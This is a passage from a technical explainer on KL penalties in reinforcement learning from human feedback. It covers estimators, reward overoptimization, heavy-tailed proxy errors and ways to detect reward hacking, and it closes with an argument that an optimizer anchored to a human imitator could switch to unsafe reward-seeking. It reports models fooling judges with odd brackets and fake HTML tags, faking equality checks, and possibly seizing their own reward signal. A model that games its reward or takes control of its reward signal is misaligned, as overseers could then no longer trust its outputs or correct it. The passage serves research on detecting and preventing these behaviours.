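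Neither method excludes a behaviour unless its reference probability is exactly zero. A standard language model gives every token some probability above zero, so in practice the penalty excludes only what the designers have blocked by other means. They can still make rare behaviours rarer by lowering the reference model's temperature, as Ziegler and colleagues did, which shifts probability toward the likeliest tokens. At their setting of 0.7, a token with odds of one in a million drops to about one in 370 million. This also removes some harmless variety.

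### Estimating the divergence from samples

The exact divergence is a sum over every possible response, so training code estimates it from the tokens the policy happens to produce. The usual estimators go back to a blog post by Schulman (2020), *Approximating KL Divergence*. With ρ for the reference probability of a sampled token divided by its learned probability, they are

- K1 = −ln ρ
- K2 = (ln ρ)²/2
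- K3 = ρ − 1 − ln ρ

K1 and K3 are unbiased estimators of the KL divergence, but K2 is biased. K2 and K3 are never negative, whereas single K1 estimates often are. *Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* points out that even an average of K1 estimates can be negative, although the true divergence can't.

Programmers often prefer K3 because it is less noisy. That depends on how the policy has changed, as we can see by working out all three for a choice between two tokens, A and B:

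| Probability of A, reference → learned | True KL | K1: standard deviation | K2: average | K3: standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% → 50% | 0.020 | 0.20 | 0.021 | 0.003 |
| one in a million → 10% | 1.056 | 3.5 | 6.6 | 3.2 |
| 10% → one in a million | 0.105 | 0.01 | 0.006 | 100 |

When the policies are close, K3 is far steadier. When the policy has nearly stopped doing something the reference does often, K3 is 0.005 for almost every sample but about 100,000 for one in a million. A dashboard that tracks K3 would show a twentieth of the true divergence until that rare sample appeared. *Better Estimation* avoids this by using the models' probabilities for every possible next token instead of only the sampled one, which gives the exact divergence each time in this example.

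K3 is also easy to get wrong. The appendix of *SeRL* (2025), a paper on training with little data, prints the formula with the ratio inverted. For the second row of the table, that version would average about 10,000 on tokens from the learned policy, while the true value is about 1. According to the documentation for PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, K3 is unbiased only on tokens sampled from the policy. On other text, its average is still non-negative but estimates neither direction of KL.

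### In the reward or in the loss

An estimator can have the right average and still train the model wrongly. Training follows the gradient, the direction in parameter space that improves the objective fastest. Updating the policy changes the divergence because it changes both the log ratio of each response and how often the policy produces that response. Subtracting the estimate from the reward accounts only for the change in frequency. Adding it to the loss (the quantity that training minimizes) accounts only for the change in log ratios, because automatic differentiation can't follow the random sampling.

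For K1, the first effect averages to zero, since probabilities sum to 1 and raising some must lower others. K1 in the reward therefore gives the correct gradient, and K1 in the loss gives no anchor at all, only noise. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, worked through the four common combinations and trained two language models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems with each:

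| Estimator and place | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in reward | Correct | Stable |
| K1 in loss | Zero | Unstable in several runs |
| K3 in reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse at every β tried |
| K3 in loss | That of forward KL, token by token | Stable |

The last row is the standard choice in GRPO, a popular algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt. Two alternatives, RLOO and REINFORCE++, put K1 in the reward, according to *SeRL*. A designer who follows the GRPO recipe believes the penalty is on reverse KL, and the logged values do estimate reverse KL, but training penalizes forward KL.

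This difference is large for rare behaviours. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) gives the optimum under a forward KL penalty as β × ref(y)/(C − r(y)), where C makes the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose a single token decides the one-in-a-million behaviour from before. At β = 0.1, its probability rises to 90% under forward KL, compared with 2.2% under reverse KL. At β = 0.2, the figures are 80% and 0.015%. Forward KL keeps the behaviour rare only if β is larger than the behaviour's extra reward. To judge a claim about a KL anchor, a reader therefore needs to know which estimator the code used and where it was applied, as well as the value of β.

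*EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) and Yao and colleagues both show that using K2 in the loss gives the correct reverse-KL gradient for each token, even though K2's value is a biased estimate of the KL. Yao and colleagues report K3's value but train on K2's gradient. However, any penalty in the loss treats each token separately. An early token may add little divergence itself but lead to text where every later token diverges, and only a penalty in the reward counts that later divergence against the early token.

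Shah and colleagues found that K1 in the reward also gave better models than K3 in the loss. At β = 0.05, the 7-billion-parameter model scored, in relative terms, 6% higher on mathematics and 19% higher on science questions outside its training. For the other model, the gains were 16% and 4%. The same β anchors the model with different strength in the two methods, so some of the gap may come from that difference rather than from the bias. The tests measured only accuracy, and lower values of β usually did better on them, so they don't show how large β should be for safety.

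Large training runs often use responses that an older version of the policy generated, because waiting for fresh ones is slow. All four combinations are then biased. Even so, K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss kept such runs stable where they were unstable with no penalty. β was only 0.005, so if a correct answer earns 1 unit of reward, it offsets the penalty for 200 nats of divergence. A penalty this small may steady training, but it can't keep any rewarded behaviour rare.

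### Adjusting β or moving the reference

Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at quite different divergences, so for some experiments they set a target divergence and adjusted β to reach it. After each batch, they computed the relative error, (KL − target)/target, limited it to between −0.2 and 0.2, and multiplied β by 1 + 0.1 × error. Since β changes by at most 2% per batch, doubling it takes at least about 35 batches. Their targets were 6 nats for vivid description and 10 nats for cheerful text, over continuations of only 24 tokens.

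This turns the penalty into a soft limit on divergence. However, when the policy stays below the target, the controller lowers β until the policy moves further, even if the extra distance adds very little reward. The controller can also be slow to react if the policy finds an exploit.

Other methods adjust β for each training example. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains on pairs of responses that people have ranked, using the log ratio between policy and reference as the reward. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) estimates whether a slightly smaller or larger β would separate the preferred response from the rejected one more clearly, then uses that β for the pair. This method beat ordinary DPO on chatbot benchmarks. But it chooses β by how well the model tells good responses from bad ones,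 so it can loosen the anchor without checking which outputs might become more likely.

The estimate relies on the fact that, at the optimum, averaging the logits (unnormalized log-probabilities) of the trained model and the reference gives roughly the policy that training with a larger β would have produced. An equal average corresponds to doubling β. In the single-token example this is exact, and it brings the behaviour from 99.8% back down to 2.2%. Although two words cannot be averaged, a designer can average two language models' logits after training. This keeps the policy closer to the reference without retraining, but it requires running both models.

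Moving the reference during training lets the policy drift further from the original model. Lee and colleagues describe TR-DPO, which periodically replaces the reference with the current policy, and *EMA Policy Gradient* anchors to a moving average of the policy's past parameters. If training reaches the optimum, resets the reference to the current policy and reaches the optimum again, it multiplies the odds of the rewarded behaviour by e^(1/β) twice. Two rounds at β = 0.1 therefore have the same result as one round at β = 0.05. A behaviour that started at one in a million reaches 2.2% after the first round and 99.8% after the second. Each round looks well anchored on its own, so evaluators have to measure divergence from the original model.

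A designer can also use several references and penalize a weighted sum of the divergences from them. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* proves that this is equivalent to using a single reference, their normalized geometric mean. Any behaviour that has zero probability under one reference is therefore excluded. If no reference gives the behaviour zero probability, one that makes it more likely weakens the protection from one that makes it less likely. For example, if one reference gives the behaviour a probability of one in a million, another gives it 1%, and they have equal weight, the combined reference gives it about one in 10,000. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy then produces the behaviour 69% of the time, compared with 2.2% under the first reference alone. Adding references helps with safety only if the new ones give the behaviour at least as low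 a probability, and a model that merely imitates careful people may not.

### How much data the penalty saves

A penalty can also save data, as in Liu's result for problems with many steps. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, treat each response as a single action with a noisy rating. To get within ε of the best penalized score, their algorithm needs a number of ratings that grows roughly as

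ln N × max(D²/β², 1/(βε))

where N counts the reward functions the learner has to tell apart. The second term is smaller than the usual 1/ε² by a factor of β/ε, the same saving as in Liu's bound. The saving comes from curvature. With a penalty, the objective is like a smooth hill, and a small error in the estimated reward moves the policy slightly off the top, which costs only the square of the error. Zhao and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on the 1/(βε) term when ε is small.

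The other term, D²/β², depends on coverage, which is how well a reward estimate that fits the reference model's own responses must also fit all others. With β = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, this term is the larger of the two once D² passes 100. The algorithm first collects ratings of the reference model's responses, trains an intermediate policy, and then collects the remaining ratings on that policy's responses. When people compare responses instead of rating them, the bound gains a factor of e^B, where B is the largest possible reward. This factor is about 22,000 for B = 10.

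Another version of the result replaces D with the largest factor by which a policy within a certain KL divergence can raise the probability of any response. This factor may still be enormous close to the reference, since a policy within 1 nat can make a one-in-a-million response about 95,000 times as likely. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes no coverage assumption. Instead, its learner tries responses that might score well and whose reward is still uncertain, which is efficient but involves deliberately searching through unfamiliar behaviour.

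As in Liu's bound, ε in these theorems is the gap from the penalized optimum, so it excludes the anchor's bias. Suppose the one-in-a-million response is a real improvement worth 1 unit of reward. At β = 0.1, the penalized optimum produces it only 2.2% of the time. A learner could come within 0.001 of that optimum and still miss 98% of the available reward, however much data it had. The theorems also assume that ratings average out to the true reward, so a policy that has learned to exploit a faulty proxy can meet the same standard just as quickly.

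## How to detect a policy exploiting its reward while still near the prior

Detecting reward exploitation requires a measure of quality that training doesn't optimize. Proxy reward isn't enough, because it rises both when answers improve and when the policy exploits a flaw in the reward. KL divergence can't distinguish these cases either, because it measures only how far the policy has moved from the prior.

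### Measuring exploitation with a gold reward

Human ratings are too expensive to collect at every stage of training, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced human raters with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers set a tenth aside for testing and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized language models, mostly with 1.2 billion parameters, against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

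They did this both by reinforcement learning, using PPO with no KL penalty, and by best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n sampling leaves the language model unchanged. The model writes n answers, and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

One test question asked what is full of holes but still holds water. The best of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 described a tornado full of sharp debris. Its proxy score was 0.90, but its gold score was −0.34. Single questions are erratic, but averages over many questions follow smooth curves in which the gold score rises and then falls while the proxy score keeps climbing. If d is the square root of KL(learned to initial policy), the fitted curves are

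best-of-n: gold = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold = d × (a − b × ln d)

The initial policy scores zero. The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Roughly, a sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and b sets how fast the proxy's flaws offset that rise.

To find the peaks, we set the slopes to zero. The best-of-n slope is a − 2bd, so the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b), with a height of a²/(4b). The slope for reinforcement learning is a − b ln d − b, which puts the peak at d = e^(a/b − 1), with a height of b × e^(a/b − 1). Dividing each curve by its peak height removes a and b altogether:

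| KL, relative to KL at the peak | Share of peak gain, best-of-n | Share of peak gain, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| one quarter | 75% | 85% |
| equal | 100% | 100% |
| 2 times | 83% | 92% |
| 4 times | 0% | 61% |
| 7.4 times | below the initial policy | 0% |

With reinforcement learning, stopping at a quarter of the best KL loses 15% of the gain, while stopping at four times the best KL loses 39%. A designer who doesn't know the best KL should therefore err toward stopping early.

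Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. They are less sure of the other curve near the start, where its slope is infinite.

No single KL value is safe for every reward model. With larger proxies, b fell smoothly while the a for reinforcement learning hardly changed. The gold score peaks at a KL of e^(2(a/b − 1)), so raising a/b from 2 to 3 moves the peak from 7.4 nats to 55. More training data for the proxy also helped, though below about 2,000 comparisons the proxies did little better than chance. Policy size mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than the smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

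These curves could understate the problem, because the gold model may share flaws with proxies trained on its labels, and people's ratings can differ from what they want.

### Why equal KL doesn't mean equal optimization

Best-of-n sampling has a known KL divergence. Rank every possible answer by proxy score and let u, between 0 and 1, be the fraction of the model's answers that score lower. Ordinary answers have u spread evenly, while the best of n has density n × u^(n−1). Averaging the logarithm of that density gives

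KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the reference model is 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10 nats for n = 60,000. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning reached a far larger KL for the same improvement. Without a penalty, its KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Some of that increase is unrelated to reward, since a policy can change its phrasing in many ways that the reward model scores equally.

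But reinforcement learning can also do far more damage than best-of-n at the same KL. Best-of-n can multiply an answer's probability by at most n, so at n = 1,000 it produces a one-in-a-million exploit about once in a thousand answers. A policy with the same KL of 5.9 nats could produce that exploit 48% of the time if training raised only the exploit's probability.

So the risk at a KL of 6 nats under one training method is a poor guide to the risk at 6 nats under another. Gao and colleagues found that the proxy score was a better basis for comparison. When they plotted gold score against proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning had a wider gap between the two scores early on and reached a higher peak gold score.

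### Does the KL penalty do more than stop training early?

In separate runs, Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty. A larger penalty made the policy settle at a smaller KL divergence, but the gold score at any given divergence was about the same with or without the penalty, so its effect on the gold score was like that of early stopping. The penalty also raised the proxy score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores.

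They warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. Even the runs "without a penalty" were constrained, because PPO limits how far each update moves from a recent policy.

More recent evidence suggests that a KL penalty is more than a form of early stopping. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained three sizes of chat model with and without the penalty and stopped each run early, based on its win rate. The penalty added 4 to 9 percentage points to the win rate, whereas the two versions should have done about equally well if it were only a form of early stopping. The researchers tuned the penalty's strength, β, for each model, so a designer who doesn't may gain less.

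### When a tiny divergence is enough

Whether gold reward falls depends on the kind of error in the proxy. Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy is the gold reward plus independent noise, and the reward and noise are normally distributed with equal variance, half of any rise in the proxy is real. The policy then improves more slowly than it seems to but never gets worse. The falls in their experiments need another explanation, such as a reward model that has learned to favour long answers from data in which longer answers happened to be better.

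*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that when the error in a proxy reward is heavy-tailed, some policies earn arbitrarily high proxy reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the prior, without any gain in true value. An error is heavy-tailed if large values become rare more slowly than any exponential, and light-tailed if they become rare at least exponentially fast, as in a normal distribution.

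The proof constructs such a policy. Choose a threshold t and call the prior's probability of an error above it tail(t). Raise that probability to c/t, scale down everything else to make room, and leave the policy otherwise unchanged. Errors above t now occur a fraction c/t of the time and are each worth at least t, so they add about c or more to the average reward. The KL cost is at most about

(c/t) × ln[1/tail(t)]

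For a heavy tail, ln[1/tail(t)] grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the cost shrinks to zero as t increases. With c = 10, a heavy tail of 1/t³ and a light tail of e^(−t) compare like this:

| Threshold t | Share of answers above it | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

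In every row, the policy gains at least about 10 units of proxy reward. With the heavy tail, it can get them from one vastly overrated answer in 100,000 and remain almost indistinguishable from the prior. With the light tail, gaining 10 units requires a KL divergence of at least 7.6 nats from the prior. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any light-tailed quantity, a small KL allows only a small change in the average. If true value is light-tailed, its average therefore barely changes while the proxy reward rises sharply.

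The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training won't necessarily find them. Capping the reward rules them out. Many RLVR rewards are already capped because they run from 0 to 1. A cap doesn't prevent ordinary exploitation, though; for example, the coding model that learned to fake equality checks was exploiting a capped reward.

Kwa and colleagues then measured the tails of the score distributions of two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and the larger one to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model as well. Most of the distributions looked light-tailed, though the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for inputs that the larger model overrated. The highest-scoring one they found scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for ordinary text, but it was so improbable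 that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. They couldn't search every possible text, so worse inputs may exist.

Light-tailed error is reassuring only if it is independent of true value, in which case weakening the penalty makes true value rise without limit. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which true value follows a standard normal distribution and the proxy has errors, with variance 4, only for answers whose true value is between −1 and 1. The highest proxy scores then nearly all belong to mediocre answers with large positive errors. As optimization increases, true value should approach 1 and stop improving, because the better answers in that range need smaller errors to reach a high score. Kwa and colleagues say instead that it falls back to 0. They think this kind of dependence explains why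 Gao and colleagues saw gold scores fall, although heavy-tailed errors in those reward models could also explain it.

### Penalizing the ratio itself

KL divergence tolerates rare exploits because it counts only the logarithm of how many times likelier each one has become. The chi-squared divergence counts the ratio itself:

χ² = average of (learned probability / prior probability) − 1

where the average is over the learned policy's answers. For the three changes used earlier to compare distance measures:

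| Probability of A, prior → learned | KL(learned to prior) | χ² |
|---|---|---|
| 40% → 50% | 0.020 | 0.042 |
| one in a million → 10% | 1.056 | about 10,000 |
| 10% → one in a million | 0.105 | 0.111 |

The heavy-tail construction also has a large χ² that keeps growing with t. At t = 10,000, its χ² is a million, while its KL is 0.02 nats.

If a penalty of β × χ² replaces the KL penalty, the best policy multiplies each answer's probability by a factor that grows linearly with the answer's reward instead of exponentially. The earlier one-in-a-million behaviour, which earns 1 unit more than anything else, then appears in 6 responses per million at β = 0.1, compared with 2.2% of responses under the KL penalty. At β = 0.05, it appears in 11 per million, compared with 99.8% under the KL penalty. The χ² penalty also keeps a rare behaviour just as rare when it is a real improvement.

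In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) apply this idea to DPO. They replace the logarithm of the probability ratio with the ratio plus its logarithm, a one-line code change. They prove that the amount of data their method needs depends on how well the data cover the policy it is compared with. Methods with only a KL penalty can need data that cover every policy training might consider, including those that exploit gaps in the data.

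Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use χ² to bound exploitation directly. They assume that proxy and true reward have a correlation r on the prior's own behaviour, and they call it reward hacking when optimizing the proxy leaves true reward below the prior's. We can get a guarantee in two steps. Measure both rewards in standard deviations under the prior, and split the proxy into r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times an uncorrelated error. Changing the policy can raise the average error by at most √χ², so

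true gain ≥ [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)] / r

Suppose the proxy has risen by 1.5 standard deviations and χ² is 4. If r = 0.9, the true reward must have risen by at least 0.7 standard deviations. If r = 0.5, the lower bound is negative, so improvement isn't guaranteed.

Language models are usually much too far from their reference for this bound to help. χ² is always at least e^KL − 1, so a policy with a KL divergence of 10 nats from its reference has a χ² of at least 22,000. With r = 0.9, the proxy would have to rise by 65 standard deviations before the bound guaranteed anything.

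Laidlaw and colleagues also recommend comparing the states a policy reaches, as well as its choices in each state, because small changes in action can lead to new states. In their traffic simulator, average speed is a good proxy for short journey times under normal driving, but stops being one when a policy optimizes it. They estimate the divergence between the learned and reference policies with a network trained to distinguish their behaviour. In tests on traffic, pandemic policy, blood-sugar control and a language model, penalizing this divergence gave better true reward than penalizing differences in action probabilities alone. The χ² version of the penalty was also generally less sensitive to the choice of β than the KL version.

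Few developers have switched. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, KL was still the most popular choice in 2026, and teams often drop alternatives when they train their next model.

### Improving the reward instead of tightening the anchor

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, object to relying on any such restriction. A tighter KL limit keeps the policy closer to the prior, but training still maximizes the same wrong reward within that limit. They call the KL penalty a last-resort hedge and prefer to correct the reward.

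The method considers all rewards within some distance of the proxy. It picks the policy with the smallest worst-case loss compared with the best policy for the true reward. If two answers have proxy scores of 1.0 and 0.8 and the total error in those scores could be as large as 0.5, the method chooses them with probabilities of 70% and 30% instead of always choosing the first. In practice, it adds a bonus to the rewards of sampled answers, and the assumed error grows with the KL divergence from the initial policy.

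They tested it on a model with half a billion parameters, using a separate reward model as gold and averaging over five runs:

| Method | Highest gold gain | Proxy gain at that point | KL at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 39 |
| Protecting against the worst-case reward | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33 |
| Protecting against the worst-case loss relative to the best policy | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32 |

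The comparison has no version with an explicit KL penalty, so it shows that correcting the reward can help but doesn't show that it works better than anchoring. The same paper also gives a reason to keep KL small. For any positive s, the proxy's average error under the learned policy is at most

(1/s) × [KL + ln(average of e^(s × error) under the prior)]

where error means its absolute size. When errors are light-tailed, a small KL therefore does limit the damage. When they are heavy-tailed, the average on the right is infinite and the bound says nothing, which agrees with Kwa and colleagues.

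The most direct fix is to collect new ratings on the policy's current answers and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit from their curve. If k rounds each cover an equal share of the distance d, and a and b stay the same, the gold score rises by b × d × ln k. At the original peak, four rounds would multiply the gain by 2.4. They didn't test this, and they expect the formula to fail when rounds are very short.

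### Resetting the reference and flattening the reward

Ackermann and colleagues try to keep training where the proxy is accurate. They argue that exploits tend to be fragile. A judge might give full marks to a wrong answer with one odd arrangement of brackets, but a slight change would lose the reward. A good answer usually stays good when slightly reworded. The length of the gradient measures how steeply reward changes with the policy's parameters, so their method, gradient regularization, subtracts a penalty proportional to its square. This requires a second gradient calculation at slightly shifted parameters. In one experiment, that raised the time per update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the answers took 7.4 seconds.

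They also tested reference resets, which periodically replace the reference model with the current policy. On a summarization task with a gold reward model, resets raised three models' win rates against reference summaries (from 62% to 78%, 69% to 76%, and 54% to 70%) and left a fourth model's at about 82%.

That result is surprising because, at the optimum, resets only amount to a smaller β, yet no fixed β in Ackermann and colleagues' experiments matched them. They attribute the difference to the path training takes. After each reset, reward climbed and the gradient was large. Once reward levelled off, the gradient shrank and the proxy became more accurate on the policy's own answers, so the next round started from a policy that the proxy could score more accurately. Resetting as soon as reward stalls would miss that phase.

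They then compared the methods on chat, scored by win rate, and on school mathematics, scored by true accuracy. In the mathematics runs, a small language model judged the answers during training:

| Task and model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Resets | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 17.4% | 18.5% |
| Chat, 1.5 billion | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 27.1% | 29.2% |
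| Chat, 3 billion | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| Mathematics, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | not tested | 41.0% |
| Mathematics, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | not tested | 67.8% |

Without a penalty, the larger mathematics model lost nearly all its ability. In runs with the smaller model, Ackermann and colleagues saw the policy fool the judge with extra brackets and invented HTML tags.

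Unlike an anchor, though, gradient regularization lets the policy move any distance from the original model. It also doesn't keep a rare behaviour rare if the reward for it is broad and flat, as it might be when a judge rewards flattery in any wording. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method could even favour such an exploit. Their theory also assumes continuous actions, whereas words are discrete.

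### What to plot during training

The most useful plot shows the proxy reward and an independent check as two curves, with √KL from the original model, not from a reset reference, on the horizontal axis. The check could be fresh human ratings, a reward model trained on different data, or hidden tests. Exploitation has probably begun when the proxy keeps rising while the check starts to fall. A steadily widening gap is weaker evidence, since ordinary noise in the proxy also causes one.

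The check needs enough samples to detect small declines. With 1,000 comparisons per checkpoint, a win rate near 50% must fall by about 4.4 percentage points between two checkpoints for the drop to be significant at the 95% level. Smaller declines are detectable only as a trend over several checkpoints.

Averages can hide a rare exploit. If a policy raises the probability of one answer from one in a million to 1%, the average KL is only 0.08 nats, but the log ratio for that answer is 9.2. It helps to plot the highest rewards and log ratios in each batch as well as the means, and to have people read the answers that are extreme on both. For a 95% chance of finding an exploit that occurs once in 1,000 answers, about 3,000 samples are needed.

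Other signals come from inside the training run:

| What to plot | Pattern that suggests exploitation | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | It rises again late in training while proxy reward jumps | It also rises after a reference reset, and a broad, flat exploit may not raise it |
| Each part of the reward separately | An easy part, such as formatting, approaches its maximum while correctness stalls | The parts may simply differ in difficulty |
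| Accuracy by difficulty of question | Easy questions improve while hard ones get worse | Small groups of questions give noisy results |
| Energy loss in the final layer | It rises far above its level in the SFT model | It also rises during normal training |

The third pattern can occur even when a program checks every answer correctly. In an unregularized run by Ackermann and colleagues, accuracy on the easiest mathematics questions rose from 87.0% to 87.9% between steps 250 and 1,000, while accuracy on the hardest fell from 15.2% to 14.3%. Accuracy rose on both sets of questions with gradient regularization.

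*The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measures energy loss in a language model's final layer. This is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers entering the layer minus the same sum for the numbers leaving it, averaged over the tokens of a response. Across four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, energy loss rose during training and was especially high in responses that GPT-4 identified as exploiting the reward. Miao and colleagues also trained with a penalty on changes in energy loss. On general chat prompts, GPT-4 preferred the resulting model to one trained with a KL penalty 51% of the time, preferred the KL-penalized model 20% of the time, and rated the rest as ties. But once training penalizes a signal, the policy may learn to keep it low while still exploiting the reward, so a designer who wants to detect exploitation should leave at least one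 signal out of training.

Choosing the checkpoint with the best score on the independent check, or tuning β to improve that score, also mildly optimizes against the check. A final set of ratings not used in those choices gives a fairer estimate of how good the chosen model is, but only for the qualities the raters were asked to judge.

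## What goes wrong when the prior only imitates a trusted policy

A base language model has only learned to predict text, so it imitates the people who wrote that text. Designers may trust those people, but a KL penalty ties the learned policy to the imitation. Cohen and colleagues argue that a capable optimizer can exploit the difference between the people and the imitation to produce harmful behavior that the people would never engage in, even if the imitation is as good as the data allow.

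The danger comes more from the optimizer than from the imitator. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) explain why they reject six arguments that an advanced imitator of humans would threaten human extinction. An imitator that gives a harmful action a probability of one in a million takes it about once in a million tries, but reinforcement learning can make the same action routine if it earns reward.

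### Two small divergences and an infinite one

If two towns each lie within 10 km of a third, they lie within 20 km of each other. KL divergence has no such rule, which mathematicians call the triangle inequality. Cohen and colleagues show this with a coin. Suppose the trusted policy always plays tails. The imitator has seen only tails but gives heads a probability of 1%, and the learned policy copies the imitator exactly:

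| Divergence | Role | Nats |
|---|---|---|
| KL(trusted to imitator) | Imitation error, which pretraining reduces | 0.01 |
| KL(learned to imitator) | What the anchor limits | 0 |
| KL(learned to trusted) | What the designer cares about | infinite |

The learned policy can also go beyond 1% and play heads every time, at a KL divergence of 4.6 nats from the imitator. In general, if the imitator gives probability q to something the trusted policy never does, the imitation error is only about q nats, and a learned policy that always does it has a KL divergence of ln(1/q) from the imitator. For q = 0.001, the imitation error is 0.001 nats, which would be very hard to notice in a training loss, and the divergence is 6.9 nats.

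Penalizing KL(learned to trusted) directly would be better, but designers can't do this with demonstrations alone. As Papadopoulos and Vouros (2025) point out in *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning*, the calculation needs the expert's probability for whatever the learned policy does, and demonstrations show only what the expert did. Demonstrations do allow an estimate of KL(expert to learned), but penalizing that direction is a poor way to prevent new behaviour.

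### Why even an ideal imitator leaves room for exploits

A better imitator would make q smaller, so the problem might fade as models improve. Theorem 1 of Cohen and colleagues is about the best imitator they can define, which uses Solomonoff induction. This imitator considers every program that could have produced the human's actions. A program of n bits starts with a weight of about 2⁻ⁿ, so short programs count for more. As data arrive, programs that predict them badly lose weight, and the imitator's prediction is the weighted average of all the programs' predictions. No computer can run this method exactly, but it is a useful model of very careful prediction that considers a wide range of explanations.

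The theorem applies when something unprecedented happens, such as the agent's billionth time step. The proof goes like this:

1. Take any program that fits the human's behaviour so far. A longer program behaves identically until the unprecedented event, then switches to a policy that earns close to the highest possible reward.
2. The extra code has to describe the event, the reward function and a target level of reward. Call its length Δ bits. The longer program then starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original.
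3. Before the event, the two programs make the same predictions, so human data can't change the ratio of their weights.
4. Every program in the mixture has a longer twin of this kind. When the event occurs, the twins together hold at least a fraction 2^(−Δ) of the total weight.
5. The imitator therefore gives every sequence of later actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the reward-seeking policy gives it. The KL divergence from the switch onwards is at most Δ × ln 2 nats, however long the policy keeps running.

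(The printed theorem divides by ln 2 instead of multiplying, which gives a looser bound that is still true.)

A learned policy can keep its KL divergence at zero by copying the imitator until the event, then use its whole KL budget to switch to different behavior. The switch adds to the divergence only once. The humans' own caution makes no difference, because no human data exist from after the event.

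How worrying this is depends on Δ, which nobody can compute exactly. If Δ is 20 bits, the switch uses at most 13.9 nats, and if it is 100 bits, at most 69. A budget of 10 nats covers only 14 bits, less than two characters of ordinary program text, so the theorem doesn't show that such a tight budget would fail. The concern is much greater for loose budgets, because a policy that averages 0.02 nats per token uses 69 nats in about 3,500 tokens.

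The argument also assumes that pursuing near-maximal reward is dangerous. Cohen and colleagues find it fairly plausible that an agent could secure such reward permanently only through unsafe strategies, such as taking control of its own reward signal and stopping people from interfering. Someone who thinks harmless policies could earn almost as much has less reason to worry about the switch.

### Why more data helps so slowly

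The number of human actions in the training data doesn't appear in the bound. More data helps mainly because it includes more simple events, which are no longer unprecedented once they have happened. But some simple events remain unprecedented for a very long time. For example, reaching step 10¹⁰⁰ takes only a few symbols to describe, even though it is extremely far off. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They see a practical parallel in self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

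Even in familiar situations, protection grows slowly with more data. Suppose an imitator follows Laplace's rule, which gives a probability of 1/(n + 2) to an outcome that hasn't occurred in n tries. Making that outcome certain then requires a KL divergence from the imitator of 6.9 nats after a thousand tries, 13.8 after a million and 20.7 after a billion. Each thousandfold increase in data adds only 6.9 nats to the divergence needed for the exploit.

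Total variation distance would be an even weaker anchor than KL divergence, because a reward-maximizing policy would shift as much probability as the limit allows onto the highest-reward actions, even when the reference is the trusted policy itself. KL at least rules out any action to which the reference assigns zero probability, but an imitator that allows for many possible behaviors almost never rules out an action completely.

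### A teacher that stops talking

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight base model. One copy generated a student's side of a conversation, and the learned policy generated the teacher's side, with Mixtral as its reference. The policy's reward depended on how positive a small sentiment classifier rated the student's replies. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens.

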